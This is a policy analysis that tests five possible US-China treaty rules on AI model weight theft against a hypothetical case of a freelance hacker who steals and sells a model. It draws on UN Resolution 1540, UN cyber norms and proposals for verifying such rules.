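A freelancer hacks for a ministry for part of each year. Between contracts, without being asked, the freelancer breaks into a foreign AI developer's network and copies a model's weights. The freelancer offers the file to one of the ministry's provincial bureaus. The bureau refuses because it has no chips to run the model, and it tells nobody about the offer. A month later, the freelancer sells a copy to a criminal group, which runs it on a rented server in a third country.

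Suppose the freelancer's government and the developer's government had already signed an agreement containing one of five rules:

| Rule | The theft | The offer to the bureau | The sale and use of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on theft by non-state actors | Banned, if the freelancer counts as non-state | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban on theft, whoever commits it | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
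| Duty to prevent and prosecute | Must be a crime; the freelancer's government must act once it knows | Gives the government that knowledge | Must be a crime; the government must pursue the seller |
| Ban on buying, running or passing on | Not covered | The bureau may not buy, and must report the offer | Banned for both seller and buyer |
| Shared security standards | The developer must make it harder | Not covered | Not covered |

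All five wordings were written for this analysis, but most resemble existing statements or texts. Scott Bessent's remark about "nonstate actors" is closest to the first. Paul Triolo's proposed red lines, as MacCarthy and Schonander quote them, list "model theft" separately from use by non-state actors, so they could support either ban on theft. The duty to prosecute adapts two UN texts about other dangers. The ban on buying uses verbs from one of those texts and adds an invented duty to report. The security standards go further than the technical exchanges that several researchers have suggested.

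### A ban on theft by non-state actors

Because the agreement would bind governments, this rule would in practice require each of them to outlaw and punish weight theft by private people. The freelancer had a contract with the ministry, but not for this job, and would probably count as non-state under Resolution 1540's definition. The freelancer's government could still claim otherwise, since it holds the contracts.

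People who work with the resolution have had trouble with its definition of "non-state actor". Participants in a workshop described by the Nautilus Institute (2011) found the term's meaning "particularly fuzzy", both in law and across political cultures. They wanted to identify such actors in supply chains, including commodity brokers and corrupt officials. A corrupt official holds a state office while working for private gain, much like a moonlighter with a government job.

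The resolution's definition may not fit the black market in nuclear technology run by A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. The exposure of Khan's network helped prompt the resolution, according to the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 years*. But Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, doubted that the resolution clearly covered the network, because it was closely tied to the Pakistani state and the lines of authority had been blurred so that the state could deny involvement.

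Under this rule, a government could order a contractor to steal weights without breaking the agreement, as long as the contractor had lawful authority. The other side could count arrests but couldn't see the contractor's instructions. Most governments could sign such a pact without giving up much. Those that refused would most likely fear that the other side would use it to demand action against ordinary companies.

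### A ban on theft, whoever commits it

If the rule covered every thief, a government would gain nothing by claiming a freelancer as its own, because it would be admitting that it had broken the agreement. If the freelancer had acted alone, the government would have a criminal to arrest. A ban without a purpose clause would also avoid the dispute over commercial motives that made the 2015 agreement hard to enforce.

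But the government in the example has stolen nothing, and buying the file wouldn't have counted as theft either. A ministry that wanted a foreign model could tell its contractors what it would pay and wait for offers.

The other side could verify very little, because it would still have to find out who had ordered a theft. It couldn't distinguish a government that had stopped stealing models from one that was still stealing them undetected.

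Intelligence services would probably object most, since the 2015 agreement left them free to spy for national security and an advanced AI model is an obvious target. China, which gives most of its models away, might also ask what it would get in return. Washington could, for example, promise not to break into Chinese laboratories for other purposes, but American agencies might find that harder to accept than a ban on copying weights.

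### A duty to police one's own territory

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes three main duties on every state. States must not support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against non-state actors who make, acquire, possess, transfer or use such weapons, and against anyone who helps or finances them. They must also control the weapons and related materials at home, including by accounting for them, guarding them and stopping illegal brokering.

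The duty to stop brokering would be useful against the trade in stolen model weights. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the resolution was partly a response to private manufacturers, shippers and brokers who increasingly supplied weapons programmes. A similar rule for AI could cover a data broker like Zhou Shuai, who allegedly sold data that others had stolen.

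The second model is a UN norm from 2015, which asks states not to "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by computer. According to an expert group's 2021 report to the United Nations, a government that learns of such an act, or receives a notice in good faith, should take reasonable steps to investigate and stop it, but doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks. The report also says that the victim's government should send a notice and that the recipient should acknowledge it, which doesn't imply agreement. The norm is voluntary, as are the ten others that UN members reaffirmed with it in July 2025 in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025).

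In the example, such a duty would begin to matter when the freelancer approached the bureau, since the government may have known nothing until then. The bureau is part of the state, so what it knows should count as what the government knows. A government that left the freelancer free to sell the weights a month later would have failed in its duty. Unfortunately, this also gives bureaus a reason to avoid learning where a file came from.

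*Due diligence in cyberspace* (Kastelic, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies several gaps in the norm that a drafter would have to fill. Strictly speaking, only a state can commit an "internationally wrongful act", so the norm's wording leaves out freelancers, although the 2021 report says the norm covers non-state actors too. Kastelic proposes the phrase "acts contrary to the rights of other States" instead. Even this wording might not cover theft from a private company, because international law doesn't clearly give a state the right not to have its companies' secrets stolen. An agreement should therefore name weight theft explicitly.

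Governments also disagree about how much they must know before the duty applies. New Zealand would limit the duty to activity a government knows about, while Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Switzerland would include activity it should have known about. The broader version would suit the example better, since the ministry employs the freelancer for part of the year and could have asked questions. But it would expose any country with a large hosting industry to complaints about hackers who rented servers there.

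This rule would give the other side more to check than a ban on theft would. That government could see whether the law existed, whether officials answered its notices and whether anyone went on trial. Arrests alone would prove little, as in 2015, when the detained hackers were not named. A stricter text could set a deadline for replies and require each government to share the suspects' names and the charges.

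A government could still protect a useful contractor by investigating slowly. It could also have its own officers steal the weights, unless the agreement banned state theft as well. Beijing would probably resist foreign enforcement of the duty. Datan notes that China was the last permanent member of the Security Council to accept Resolution 1540, and did so only after the drafters removed the word "interdict", meaning to stop shipments. Washington might hesitate because China could use the rule to demand action against the American companies that are set to hack foreign criminals with federal approval.

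A two-country agreement also couldn't require the third country to shut down the criminals' server. Another binding Security Council resolution is unlikely, and the Stimson Center finds such unified action hard to imagine now. Countries could pursue a voluntary rule through the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

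### A ban on buying, running or passing on stolen weights

A rule about what happens after the theft would suit the case of hackers who steal on speculation, because they depend on finding a buyer. In the example, the bureau would be right to refuse the file but wrong not to report it. A prompt report might have led to the freelancer's arrest before the sale, or at least warned the developer. The sale to the criminals and their use of the model would also break the rule.

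The planned channel for AI incidents could carry these reports. But according to EconoTimes, Bessent said each side would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. If somebody offered stolen American weights to a Chinese bureau, China would have to warn the United States about an American model.

A ministry could try to get around the ban by leaving the stolen weights with its contractor, which would run the model and sell the ministry the results, such as a list of software flaws. The contractor could also distil the stolen model into a new one with different weights. A drafter could address both tricks with a clause like this hypothetical one: no government may take, buy, keep or run a model's weights without the developer's permission, or pay for work done with them, and each government must stop anyone on its territory from doing so.

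The clause would need exceptions. A security company might have to examine a stolen file to confirm a leak, and police would have to hold it as evidence. If a thief posted the weights online, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA, thousands of curious people could break the rule within a day. Sellers might also deceive honest buyers, so the clause could require companies to ask for proof of origin before acquiring an advanced model privately.

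Compliance would be difficult to check, but not impossible. A developer that suspected someone of running a copy of its model could put the same unusual questions to its own model and the suspected copy and compare the answers, although further training would make the answers less similar. One government could also test the reporting duty by having its agents offer a fake model file to the other side's bureaus and seeing whether a report arrived. A single missing report would prove little, and the tests might cause a diplomatic quarrel, but officials who knew that an offer might be a test would have a reason to report it.

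The duty to report is also the main reason a government might refuse to sign. To report the freelancer, the ministry would have to expose someone who could describe its own operations in court. Some officials might also want to buy a stolen model to keep it away from criminals. That could be sensible if there were only one copy, but the freelancer could take the money and sell another.

### Security standards for developers

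If the developer stopped the freelancer at the start, the other rules would be unnecessary in this case. Shared standards might require two-person approval for copying weights and limits on outgoing data, including at outside companies that hold a copy. These measures don't depend on who employs the thief, but they wouldn't forbid attacks, so both governments could keep sending contractors to try.

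A standard for the leading developers would, for now, need to cover only a few companies. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* names three American and six Chinese companies, and argues that rules work best while an industry is this small. But the known leaks of weights came from smaller firms and people with authorised copies, so a standard for those nine companies would leave out some of the easier targets.

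In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this precedent and concludes that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable subjects for cooperation on AI. It also warns that joint work can expose secrets or let one side plant a backdoor.

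Governments could probably exchange general advice on guarding weights in the same way. Inspections would be riskier, because an inspector who checked a laboratory's defences would learn where they were weak. Without inspections, each side would mostly have to trust the other's reports. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper suggest that a technical working group could start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, unlike models whose developers keep the weights secret.

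Neither government has an obvious reason to want the other's laboratories to be secure. China would mainly help protect American secrets, and American agencies might prefer that Chinese laboratories stayed easy to enter. Both would benefit if better security kept models away from criminals, but each can improve its own laboratories without an agreement. The technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander favour could include ways to "harden attack surfaces" without any binding rules.

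### Is a loosely worded pact still worth having?

The governments may accept only a short statement against theft by non-state actors, without a definition. Supporters of such modest steps can cite Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said the proposed incident alerts don't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Sun thinks named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

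Talks have some value in themselves. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who said that talks can give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. UN members also saw their long cybersecurity negotiations as a way to build confidence, and in March 2025 they ran exercises to practise using a global directory of contacts.

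A vague pact could also settle clear cases. If a group like Lapsus$ stole a model, neither government would have much reason to protect the group, and the police could cooperate without arguing about contractors. If one government still refused to help, the other would learn something useful from the refusal. Resolution 1540 shows that a disputed definition doesn't prevent all cooperation. When Datan wrote, about a year after the resolution was adopted, 112 countries had submitted reports on their laws and controls. Those reports are evidence that countries participated, but not that the controls worked.

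The argument against signing is that a government could offer a few arrests, as China did in 2015, and use the pact as cover for its contractors. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, because an agreement that can't be verified holds back a country that honours it and gives a cheater an advantage. This objection is strong against limits on AI development or a ban on state spying, but weaker against a pact on private thieves, because an honest government gives up little by arresting them.

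The greater danger is that the victim's government would relax, or delay a public accusation to protect the new relationship. The channel might also fail when needed. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

On balance, regular contact and help with clear cases seem worth having, provided that neither government lowers its defences because the other has signed. But the negotiators could get both without the word "non-state". A one-sentence promise to act against "theft of AI models" would be even vaguer, but a government that uses contractors couldn't dismiss a complaint by saying that the pact didn't apply to its own hackers.
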